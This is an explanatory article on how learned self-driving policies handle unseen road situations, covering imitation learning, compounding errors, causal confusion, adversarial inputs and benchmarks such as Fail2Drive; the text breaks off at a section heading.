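# Learned driving policies in unseen road situations, and telling benign from malicious inputs

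## How a learned driving policy works, and what counts as unseen, dangerous or malicious

A learned driving policy is a neural network, or a chain of networks, that turns data from cameras and other sensors into a driving plan. The plan may be a path for the next few seconds or direct commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers train the policy instead of writing its rules by hand. They run the network on a large amount of recorded or simulated driving and adjust its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its output is close to what they want. The idea predates modern deep learning. ALVINN, a network from the late 1980s, mapped road images to steering commands. In 2016, a network called PilotNet steered a car on real roads after training on human demonstrations (Guan, Liu and colleagues, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

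A learned driving policy will encounter scenes that its training data doesn't include. Does it still drive safely in them, and can the car tell an input that is merely new from one that someone made to mislead it? Both answers depend on how the policy turns an image into an action, and on what "new", "dangerous" and "malicious" mean.

### From camera frame to steering command

The driver-assistance system openpilot, from the company comma.ai, is small enough to follow from end to end. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe two networks in a row. The first reduces a camera frame to a short list of numbers, its features. During training the engineers add noise that caps these features at roughly 700 bits, about the content of 88 characters of plain text, so that the policy cannot exploit quirks of the simulator. The second network takes the features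 of the last two seconds and outputs a desired acceleration and a desired curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. A curvature of 0.01 per metre means a circle with a radius of 100 metres. For a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, the front wheels must then turn by about 1.5 degrees. The next frame comes from wherever that steering has put the car. (In the version that comma.ai's customers drove, the network only steered; conventional cruise control handled the speed.)

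The traditional design splits this job among separate modules. Perception software turns the frame into a list of objects with positions, a prediction module estimates where each will go, a planner picks a path between them, and a controller follows it. Engineers can test each module alone and trace a failure to its source. But the planner receives only what perception passes on, and Guan and colleagues note that this abstraction can discard information the sensors captured. If the list of object types has no entry for a horse-drawn cart, the planner gets a wrong label or nothing.

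A single end-to-end network needs no hand-designed interfaces between its parts, because training adjusts every part towards the final driving behaviour. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy wrote of his company's system, in a post reported by Teslarati, that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the correction signals that training sends back through a network. The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely, however. Guan and colleagues extend it to systems that keep internal maps and object lists, provided that the planning objective shapes them. Goff and colleagues use it for openpilot, although they freeze the first network before training the second. Failures in an end-to-end design are hard to locate. Joint training can also produce shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own recent motion and underusing the cameras.

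A vision-language-action model for driving is a policy built around a network trained on images and text. Hu, Liu and colleagues write this policy as a = H(F(x)) in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), where x holds the images, the car's own state and any text instruction, F is the vision-language model, and H turns F's internal representation into an action a. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives timings for one such model. The model converts an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens, the units it processes. It uses these and the car's recent motion to generate a short written reason, for instance that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A decoder then produces 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart. The whole pass takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 for the written reason, and a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in that time.

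According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the decoder uses the model's stored activations for the entire sequence, which includes the images as well as that reason. The path can therefore depend on something in the images that is missing from the stated reason, so a readable explanation is only partial evidence of why the car moved.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, combines the designs. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and a slower vision-language model. Both feed a decoder that proposes paths, and a separate layer checks every proposal. The slower model helps when geometry is misleading. For example, it can prompt a detour around a burning vehicle even if the lane is physically clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls vision-language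 models too slow for real-time control. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's 99 milliseconds, though NVIDIA's driving experiments used only two front cameras. Waymo also argues that a pure end-to-end network, the approach Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have taken, does not meet its safety standard. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observed that the standards Waymo wants also favour Waymo because of its head start, and Waymo's post gives no figures comparing the designs.

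### Training a policy and testing it

Most policies start with imitation learning. Engineers collect pairs of sensor history h and human action a, and choose the parameters θ that minimise the average loss ℓ(π_θ(h), a), where π_θ(h) is the policy's output and ℓ grows with the distance between that output and a. Human driving data is plentiful, so the method scales well. But each recording shows only one driver's choice on one occasion. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that outputs one path and minimises squared error will tend to average the two and steer into the obstacle. Newer planners therefore often produce several candidate paths and rank them.

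In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own actions, often in a simulator, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. NVIDIA added a reinforcement learning stage after imitation, scoring the model's own outputs, and the results depended heavily on the choice of reward. When the engineers rewarded only the quality of the written reason, its average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the agreement between reason and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a second reward, for agreement, raised agreement to 0.85. The rate of close encounters with other road users dropped well below its starting point, from 6.9 to 3.7 per cent, only when the engineers added a third reward, for safety.

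An open-loop test compares the policy's plan with a recording, and the plan doesn't affect what happens next. The usual score is the average distance between planned and recorded positions. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, so its actions determine the next frame. The two kinds of test can rank policies in opposite orders. Goff and colleagues trained one version of openpilot purely by imitation and two others inside simulators built from real driving data. The imitation-only version had the smallest open-loop error, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. But when the closed-loop tests started the car slightly out of position, it settled properly into its lane in 5 of 24 cases, while the other two did so in all 24. Open-loop tests miss this kind of failure because they don't measure recovery or how small errors compound.

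The mismatch between open-loop scores and closed-loop driving extends well beyond one company's software. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop benchmark of 28 kinds of traffic event in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded 62 per cent of the time and a planner with hand-written rules succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Gains in open-loop score did not reliably lead to better closed-loop results. Open-loop scores still have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) points to work by Waymo in which open-loop loss tracked closed-loop failures within one family of networks, but not across families.

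Closed-loop results also need care, because safety largely confines such tests to simulation. NVIDIA's test covered 75 difficult 20-second scenes, in which the other vehicles followed their recorded paths regardless of what the car did. Adding written reasoning cut the share of runs that left the road from 17 to 11 per cent. The company also reports a 25 per cent reduction in close encounters, but that is a fall from 4 to 3 per cent. Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points, so this is very weak evidence of an improvement.

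### What "unseen" can mean

Let x stand for what the sensors deliver and y for the right driving response. The training data follow one joint distribution, P_train(x, y), and the road supplies another, P_road(x, y). Distribution shift means that the two differ. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), the difference can lie in the inputs, in the right response to a given input, or in both. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) uses the standard names: covariate shift when P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same, concept shift when P(y | x) changes. Work on object recognition adds semantic shift, the arrival of a category that the training labels lacked. On the road, at least five things can change:

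- The appearance of familiar things. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the case of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night. This is covariate shift.
- The objects. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) offers the kangaroo, which urban datasets lack. For a network that sorts objects into types, this is semantic shift.
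- The layout. Roadworks may send traffic across the central reservation, with every cone and lane marking familiar and the arrangement new. This is covariate shift again.
- The behaviour of others, such as a car that cuts across three motorway lanes at once. Each single frame may look ordinary, and the novelty lies in the sequence.
- The local rule. Most of the United States allows a right turn at a red light after a stop, and New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. The same image calls for a different action, which makes this concept shift.

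The last case depends on what x contains. If x includes the car's location, the right response to each full input stays the same, and New York is another region of x that the training data may or may not cover.

An unseen, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input is one that is unlike the training data by some stated measure. The measure is needed because no two camera frames match pixel for pixel, and an input can be OOD by one measure but not by another. It also helps to distinguish rare situations from absent ones. To build a dataset of unusual scenes, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving logs. Automatic filters kept 0.1 per cent of the distance, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03 per cent. The remaining scenes, such as furniture on the road or a flock of birds, are rare, but they were recorded, so a developer can find them and give them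 more weight in training. A situation that is absent from the data can't be reweighted, so the policy must generalise from other scenes, or the car needs a fallback such as slowing, stopping or asking a remote worker.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish three ways a traffic-sign detector can fall short. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe, meaning the conditions its makers intend it to drive in. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the training set may hold too few images of it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign that is in the data, because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. More data would help with the rare sign but might not help with the unlearned one, which wouldn't ordinarily count as new.

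### Inputs made to mislead

A benign input is one that nobody made or altered to mislead the car. Fog is benign in this sense, and so is a fallen tree. A malicious input is one that someone placed or altered in order to make the car err. The best-studied kind is the adversarial example, an input altered so that a network errs on it although a person would judge it correctly. Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations*, give the usual formal version. For a network f that correctly assigns label y to input x, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

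f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The bound ε limits the size of the change, and p determines how that size is measured. With p = ∞, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. With p = 2, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong answer ŷ, so that f(x + δ) = ŷ. The simplest method computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

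Neither half of the definition fits driving well. An attacker using tape cannot adjust every pixel by a tiny amount, but can completely change a small patch of a sign. Attacks have also used shadows, raindrops and laser beams, which no such limit on pixel changes describes. On the output side, almost any change to the image moves a planned path by about a centimetre, so a useful definition for a driving policy has to set a threshold of harm, such as leaving the lane or running a stop line.

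A threat model states what one assumes about the attacker's goal, knowledge and means, and a claim that a policy is "robust" means little without one. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can at most query the system and observe its outputs, or develop the attack on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target. Grey-box attackers fall in between. An attacker can study openpilot because it is open source, whereas Waymo's software is private. The means include how much the attacker may change, and whether the change must work on one image or on many, from every distance and angle at which a car approaches. An adaptive attack also assumes that the attacker knows the defence.

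### New, dangerous, mistaken, intended

Discussions of self-driving failures often merge four questions: whether the input is new, whether the situation is dangerous, whether the policy errs, and whether someone intended the error. Each needs its own evidence. Novelty is judged against the training data, and danger depends on what could happen to people on the road. Identifying an error requires a standard of acceptable driving, which is looser than matching the recorded path because several responses may be acceptable. Establishing intent requires evidence about what a person meant to do.

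| Scene | New? | Dangerous? | Does the policy err? | Error intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in an inflatable dinosaur costume stands on the pavement, and the car passes normally | Yes | No | No | No |
| Half a metre of water fills a dip in the road, and the car stops short of it | Perhaps not; from afar it may resemble wet asphalt | Yes | No | No |
| The policy reads a clean, common 30 sign as 80 | No | Only once the car speeds up | Yes | No |
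| Someone puts tape on the 30 sign, and the policy reads 80 | Slightly | Only once the car speeds up | Yes | Yes |

A detector that answers only the first question would flag the costume and pass the clean sign. Driving into the flooded road would be an error, and the water would be just as deep however many floods the policy had trained on. The car behaves identically in the two sign cases. A teenager decorating the sign for fun could put the same tape in the same place, and the camera images would be identical even though there was no attacker. If an attacker's tape fails to fool the policy, there is malicious intent but no error.

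## Imitation-trained drivers: growing errors and misleading cues

The imitation-only version of openpilot matched the recordings most closely but was the worst at recovering. Researchers had explained this kind of failure years earlier on much smaller problems. A policy's small errors carry the car into positions that no expert recorded. Recordings also contain cues that predict the driver's action without having caused it, and these cues can become unreliable once the policy is in control. Both problems lead to unseen situations even on an ordinary road.

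### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

Standard supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and a policy whose steering decides its next camera frame breaks that assumption. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Take a drive of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, say 0 while the car is in its lane and 1 while it is outside. Let J(π) be the expected total cost when policy π drives, and J(π*) the same for the expert. Let ε be the average probability that π picks a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. Then

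J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The argument is short. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is still in a state that the expert's driving produces. If ε_t is the error rate on the expert's states at step t, the first mistake falls on step t with probability at most ε_t. After that the proof assumes the worst: the car is somewhere the training data never covered, and each of the T − t + 1 steps from the mistake onwards costs 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

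Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = T · Tε = T²ε.

One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the decisions that the mistake can spoil.

Suppose a policy makes 10 decisions a second for 60 seconds, so T = 600, and ε is 0.0001. The chance of any mistake during the drive is at most 600 × 0.0001, or 6 per cent. A mistake can affect at most 600 decisions, so the expected number of bad decisions is at most 0.06 × 600 = 36. That is an average of up to 3.6 seconds outside the lane per drive, although in the worst case most drives have no mistakes and a few end off the road. If each mistake affected only one decision, the bound would grow linearly with T and would be 0.06. Doubling the drive to two minutes raises the two bounds to 144 and 0.12.

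The 36 is an upper bound, and the actual figure may be lower. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the same sum comes to about 18. A car that drifts ten centimetres still sees roughly what the expert saw, so its policy may well correct itself. But no better proof can remove the square from the bound in general, because in some problems the total error of plain imitation does grow with the square of the number of steps.

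### Corrections on the learner's own mistakes

The obvious remedy is to show the policy what an expert would do in the situations the policy itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A policy trained on expert recordings drives, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken there. The engineers add these labels to the old data, retrain on everything, and repeat. Finally, they keep the policy that did best in validation.

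Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Plain imitation did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

The guarantee is J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1). Here ε_N is the error rate that the best available policy achieves on the states collected over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The factor uT comes from comparing a drive in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert the rest with one in which the learner makes the first t + 1. The two drives differ only in who makes decision t + 1. If the learner disagrees with the expert there with probability ε, the expected difference in total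 cost is at most uε, and summing over all T decisions gives uTε.

The 0.06 in the example corresponds to u = 1. If the expert needs a second outside the lane to recover from a wrong action, u is 10 and the bound is 0.6. On a mountain road without a barrier, one wrong action can spoil the rest of the drive, so u is close to T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

DAgger also needs an expert who can label any state the learner reaches, and some policy that does well on all of those states together. ε_N may be much larger than 0.0001, since awkward positions are harder to drive from than normal ones. The proof also relies on a learner whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. Strongly convex losses guarantee this, but the losses of deep networks aren't strongly convex. Training also requires letting an unfinished policy make mistakes, which is hard to justify in traffic.

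Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training on recordings alone can keep error growth linear. Their result requires a loss based on the logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to the expert's action, a single policy for all time steps, a deterministic expert, and a family of policies that contains the expert. Under those conditions, interactive corrections have no general advantage without further assumptions about the policies.

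Steering, however, is continuous, and a learned steering angle never matches the expert's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with such actions, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's data. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert closely will destabilise one of them. The result may not apply to policies that commit to several actions at a time or draw their actions from a richer distribution, as diffusion models do. Widely spread demonstrations also help, which supports the old practice of adding noise to the expert's controls while recording. The proof concerns the worst case, and in a simulated walking task with continuous actions, Foster and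 colleagues found that errors did not grow with the length of the task.

DAgger remains in use for large driving models. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to SimLingo, a camera-based vision-language-action model trained on recorded simulator driving. About 80 per cent of SimLingo's failed routes on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator benchmark, involved a collision, and near-collisions were far more frequent when it drove than in its training data. In one scene it kept accelerating towards a junction with a fire engine in plain view, probably because the recordings mostly showed crossings that went well. Training on corrections raised the share of successful routes from 67 to 73 per cent. On a second benchmark, with routes about ten times as long, the driving score rose from 22 to 45. The larger gain on longer routes is consistent with compounding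 errors, though the two benchmarks also score driving differently.

The work of Zhong and colleagues also shows that an expert's corrections are not always useful. Their starting expert was a program with full knowledge of the simulated scene. It responded to most predicted collisions by braking hard along its planned route, which was sometimes not enough to prevent a crash. It also reacted to vehicles that SimLingo's cameras could not see, which taught SimLingo nothing useful. The timing of the takeover mattered most, and dropping their rule for it lowered the success rate by 7.7 percentage points. Both this method and the alternative in *DriveMLP* (2026) depend on a simulator, but the alternative needs no expert on call and rewards the policy for staying close to the recorded path as it drives. According to *CRAFT* (2026), end-to-end driving policies are still trained largely by imitation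 in states close to those the expert visits.

### Cues that predict braking without causing it

Extra rounds of data collection address positions that the recordings lack, but a policy can also learn the wrong lesson from the positions they contain. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two identical networks learn to drive from video, but only one can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That network can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake. The other network drives better despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake for a pedestrian ahead.

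This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action in the recordings but does not cause it. Held-out recordings don't expose the mistake because the expert is driving in those too, so the correlation still holds. Training fits p(A | X), the distribution of the expert's action A given the observation X, but a robust policy needs p(A | do(X)), the distribution of A if somebody set X by hand. For example, switching on the brake light by hand would not make the expert brake.

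De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the observation, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse. For driving, they cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past path predicted held-out data better, yet it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 without the path (the margins of error were wide). De Haan and colleagues propose training one network on many randomly masked versions of the input, running the policy with different masks, and keeping the mask that earns the most reward. A few dozen trial runs closed most of the gap on two simple tasks, but they did not test the method on realistic driving.

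In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found causal confusion in a driving simulator and named its most common form the inertia problem. Their policy received a camera image and the car's speed. At ten frames a second, a 30-second wait at a red light produces 300 frames of a stationary car and only a handful in which it pulls away, so predicting no throttle at zero speed is almost always correct. Once the policy is driving, that prediction keeps a stopped car at zero speed, which leads the policy to predict no throttle again.

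When Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of runs that failed through inertia rose with the hours. The 10-hour policies did best in most conditions, because the extra hours added far more ordinary driving than variety. To reduce these failures, they also trained the vision network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use cues such as free road and traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to start moving.

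A closely related fault is the copycat problem, described in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), in which a policy that sees several past frames can infer its previous action and repeat it. Researchers disagree about what to call the underlying fault. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces the classic failures to covariate shift, which arises because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. Expert corrections on the learner's own states fill the gap in the data and also break the false correlation, so the choice of diagnosis matters less than it may seem. Where engineers can't collect these corrections, they have to weaken the cue itself. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) observes that each known case has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown one of these fixes to work on another case.

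Current planners still receive the car's speed and acceleration, known as its ego status, and can rely on them too heavily. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame the architecture. Many networks mix ego status into the camera features early on, so the planner can extrapolate the current motion and largely ignore the scene. Biased data makes this worse, because about three quarters of nuScenes, a standard collection of real recordings from Boston and Singapore, is straight driving. Their system, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that builds its map of the surroundings without ego status and another that uses ego status, and a module merges the two branches' proposals. AdaptiveAD's average open-loop error was 0.47 metres, against 0.61 for VAD, the planner they compare it with, and its error on turns was 0.63 metres against 0.91.

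Tang and colleagues then falsified the speed input. With it set to zero, VAD's error rose to 5.54 metres and AdaptiveAD's to 4.08. AdaptiveAD's error was smaller, but both grew about ninefold, so this result is weak evidence that the new design relies less on speed. The gap was wider with an absurd reading of 100 metres per second, which gave errors of 14.93 metres for VAD and 5.06 for AdaptiveAD. In closed-loop driving with the speed set to zero, VAD's success rate fell from 16.9 to 3.5 per cent and AdaptiveAD's from 19.2 to 5.8. Some loss is unavoidable because a car's position in three seconds does depend on its speed, and the test can't separate that legitimate use of speed from the shortcut.

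### Six current policies and a missing pedestrian

A more direct test is to change something that should make a driver brake and see whether the plan changes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with pedestrians on six publicly released policies. Three are conventional planners (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2) and three are vision-language-action models (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to the NVIDIA model described earlier).

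The researchers took real recorded frames with a pedestrian in or near the car's path and used software to remove the pedestrian and fill the gap with plausible background. For the one policy that uses lidar, they also deleted the matching laser points. In a third version, they kept the pedestrian but darkened the picture to resemble night. As a check, they ran a separate object detector, which found the pedestrian in all of the original frames, 8.5 per cent of the frames after removal, and 90 per cent of the darkened ones. Pasting the same kind of filling onto empty road changed the policies' plans by 5 to 17 per cent as much as removing a pedestrian did, so traces of the editing explain only a small part of the results.

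From the plans that each policy made for these versions, Yang and colleagues computed five measures, which they call exams:

| Exam | What it measures | Six policies | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Planned distance divided by the distance the human drove | 0.50 to 2.19 | 1 |
| Hazard sensitivity | Safety gained by seeing the pedestrian when a plan made without them would pass within a metre (scale −1 to 1) | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.57 for the human driver |
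| Scaling | Rank correlation between that gain and how hard the car would need to brake | −0.28 to 0.23 | 0.13 for the human driver |
| Specificity | How little the plan moves when a pedestrian who requires no reaction disappears | 0.44 to 0.84 | 1 means no movement |
| Lighting | Change in the plan from removing the pedestrian, divided by the change from darkening the image | 0.23 to 0.47 | Should exceed 1 |

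Darkening the image changed every policy's plan more than removing a person did, which resembles causal confusion. Some change is defensible, since a careful driver might slow down at night, but DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37 per cent faster in the dark, SimLingo 16 per cent and LTF 12 per cent.

Yang and colleagues ran 246 scenes from Singapore through all six policies at the recorded speed and again with the speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second, giving 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where that person was about to be. They counted a response as genuine avoidance if seeing the pedestrian shifted the plan by at least half a metre on average and added at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9 per cent) met both criteria. Unfamiliar scenes can't explain most of the failures, since Yang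 and colleagues report that only SimLingo, which trained in a simulator, was out of distribution here.

A good benchmark score can hide such behaviour. DiffusionDrive rarely reaches a pedestrian because it plans only half the distance a human would drive. AutoVLA came first of the six on a standard score over 783 Singapore scenes but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby. The exams carry over only partly to a new city. Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions from the Boston frames before testing them in Singapore, and four held. The rankings for exposure and specificity carried over, but only 60 per cent of the individual values stayed within their Boston margins.

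These results are all open-loop, so the 1.9 per cent is not a collision rate, and a policy that ignored the pedestrian in one frame might have braked in the next. The pedestrians follow their recorded paths and can't step back. The altered speeds are also a problem because the recorded car was stationary in most of the Singapore scenes, so a policy given a speed of 8 metres per second receives images from a stationary car. The rate is the same at the recorded speeds alone, but it is based on only one avoidance in 53 cases. Late braking is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the pedestrians in the nuScenes frames used for the hazard-sensitivity scores were mostly 5 to 12 metres away, and a car at 8 metres per second covers that distance in 0.6 to 1.5 seconds.

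## Fail2Drive: new obstacles and behaviours in a simulator

The pedestrian exams used single recorded frames, so they couldn't show what a policy would do a second later. A simulator can run the whole encounter, and it can put a crocodile or a stack of hay bales on the road without endangering anyone. Much closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with simulated towns, traffic and sensors. But the standard CARLA benchmarks mostly test policies on the kinds of scene they trained on, so they are a weak test of how policies handle unseen situations.

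### How a simulator test can reward memorisation

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark on which SimLingo's collisions were found, is typical. It has 220 short routes, each with one of 44 kinds of event, such as a construction site in the lane. Policies usually train on the same kinds of event, built from the same small set of objects. If every construction site in training has a warning sign and a row of cones, a policy can learn to change lane whenever it detects the sign. It will then score as well on those sites as a policy that steers round anything blocking its lane.

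*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) is a benchmark that separates the two. It has 100 pairs of routes. The familiar route in each pair is standard CARLA, and the changed route keeps the same road, starting positions and traffic, altering only the thing under test. The routes average 219 metres, so a failure usually has one identifiable cause. Developers may pretrain on any outside data, but they may not train on the benchmark's routes, scenarios or new objects.

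The changes fall into 17 scenario classes in four groups. The last column gives the average relative change in the harmonic mean, a combined score defined below, for the four models that drove best on the familiar routes.

| Group | Scenario classes | Right response | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual change, steering | Car parked at an odd angle; construction site with parts removed or replaced; unfamiliar obstacle | Go round | −33.6% |
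| Visual change, speed | Partly covered stop sign; car ahead braking without brake lights; ordinary car (not an emergency vehicle) taking the right of way; animal crossing; pedestrian stepping out from behind an unfamiliar object | Slow down or stop | −7.2% |
| Behaviour | Pedestrian crossing while the car passes a construction site; pedestrians walking along the lane; fully blocked road; wall across the road | Stop, wait or follow slowly | −53.6% |
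| Robustness | Construction site beside the road; construction site in the opposite lane; picture of a child or a red light on an advertisement or bus stop; object that leaves the lane passable; crowd on the pavement | Drive on normally | −4.4% |

The comparison differs between groups of pairs. In the two visual groups, the familiar route contains a standard version of the hazard, such as a pedestrian where the changed route has a deer. In the behaviour group, a blocked road is paired with the same road with nothing on it, so the drop in that group reflects both novelty and a harder task.

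The benchmark uses two basic metrics. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes in time without any infraction. The driving score gives partial credit. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, a later paper that used the benchmark, write it as

DS = (1/n) Σ_i RC_i · Π_j p_ij,

where n is the number of routes, RC_i is the percentage of route i that the car completed, and p_ij is a penalty factor of at most 1 for its j-th infraction. If a car finishes its route but has one collision with a penalty factor of 0.6, it earns a driving score of 60 and counts as a failure in the success rate. The harmonic mean combines the two:

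HM = 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR).

It stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model can't make up for a poor success rate with a good driving score. For any metric M, the relative change between familiar and changed routes is

100 · (M_changed − M_familiar) / M_familiar.

SimLingo's success rate, for example, fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent, a relative drop of 30.6 per cent.

### Seven learned models and one set of rules

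Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models and a rule-based expert, each with three random seeds:

| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative change in success | Relative change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | −7.7% |
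| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera, language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True state of the simulation | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | −1.7% |

Across the seven learned models, the average relative drop was 22.8 per cent in success rate (15.0 percentage points) and 16.3 per cent in the harmonic mean. The driving score fell by only 8.6 per cent on average, because a car that hits something near the end of its route keeps part of its score.

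Orion had the smallest drop, but it already failed on almost half of the familiar routes, so a small drop isn't always a good sign. The result for PDMLite-F2D shows that a car can complete almost all of the changed routes. It doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rules specifically to handle the new scenarios.

### Walls, blocked roads and missing cones

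Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four models with a harmonic mean above 70 on the familiar routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0). These models failed most completely when a large wall blocked the road, although the car only had to wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove it. All four fell from a harmonic mean of about 100 to 0. In four of five cases, the wall carried a full-size picture of a road. SimLingo planned a path along the pictured road and identified a vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ didn't react to the wall either, although its lidar measures the distance to a surface regardless of what is printed on it.

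The picture can't be the whole explanation, because the fifth case was a plain brick wall, and a harmonic mean of 0 implies that no model succeeded there either. The results when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, again for 60 seconds, suggest another cause. The harmonic mean fell by 69.5 per cent for PlanT 2.0 and by 26.7 per cent for TransFuser++, the smallest drop of the four. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle in its way and still planned to drive at full speed. Every obstacle in the training scenarios had a way round it, so the models were given no examples of stopping and waiting for one to clear.

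Pedestrians walking along the lane caused a similar problem. The car should follow them slowly or overtake safely, much as it would with a cyclist. SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87 per cent of cases. It planned to slow down, but its written explanation often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it hit the pedestrians when they paused.

The unfamiliar obstacles were large and in plain view. The harmonic mean was between 11 and 12 for HiP-AD, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, and 23 for TransFuser++. In one example, the obstacle shows up clearly in TransFuser++'s lidar points, but the network fails to detect it and puts no box around it. An unfamiliar visual style probably doesn't explain the failures, because many of the new objects come from the same source as CARLA's standard ones.

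The construction sites give the best evidence of what the models had learned instead. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell from 100 to 0. When they removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. This is another case of causal confusion, because the cones and the sign always appear with the blockage that makes a lane change necessary in CARLA's standard construction scenario, and PlanT 2.0 came to depend on the cones and TransFuser++ on the sign.

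These scores come from few routes. The 100 pairs cover 17 classes, or about six pairs per class, and a single variant such as "no warning sign" has even fewer. TransFuser++ already failed most of the time with the sign in place, so its drop to 0 could partly be chance. PlanT 2.0's drop from a perfect score is much harder to explain by chance.

### Stop signs, animals and things to ignore

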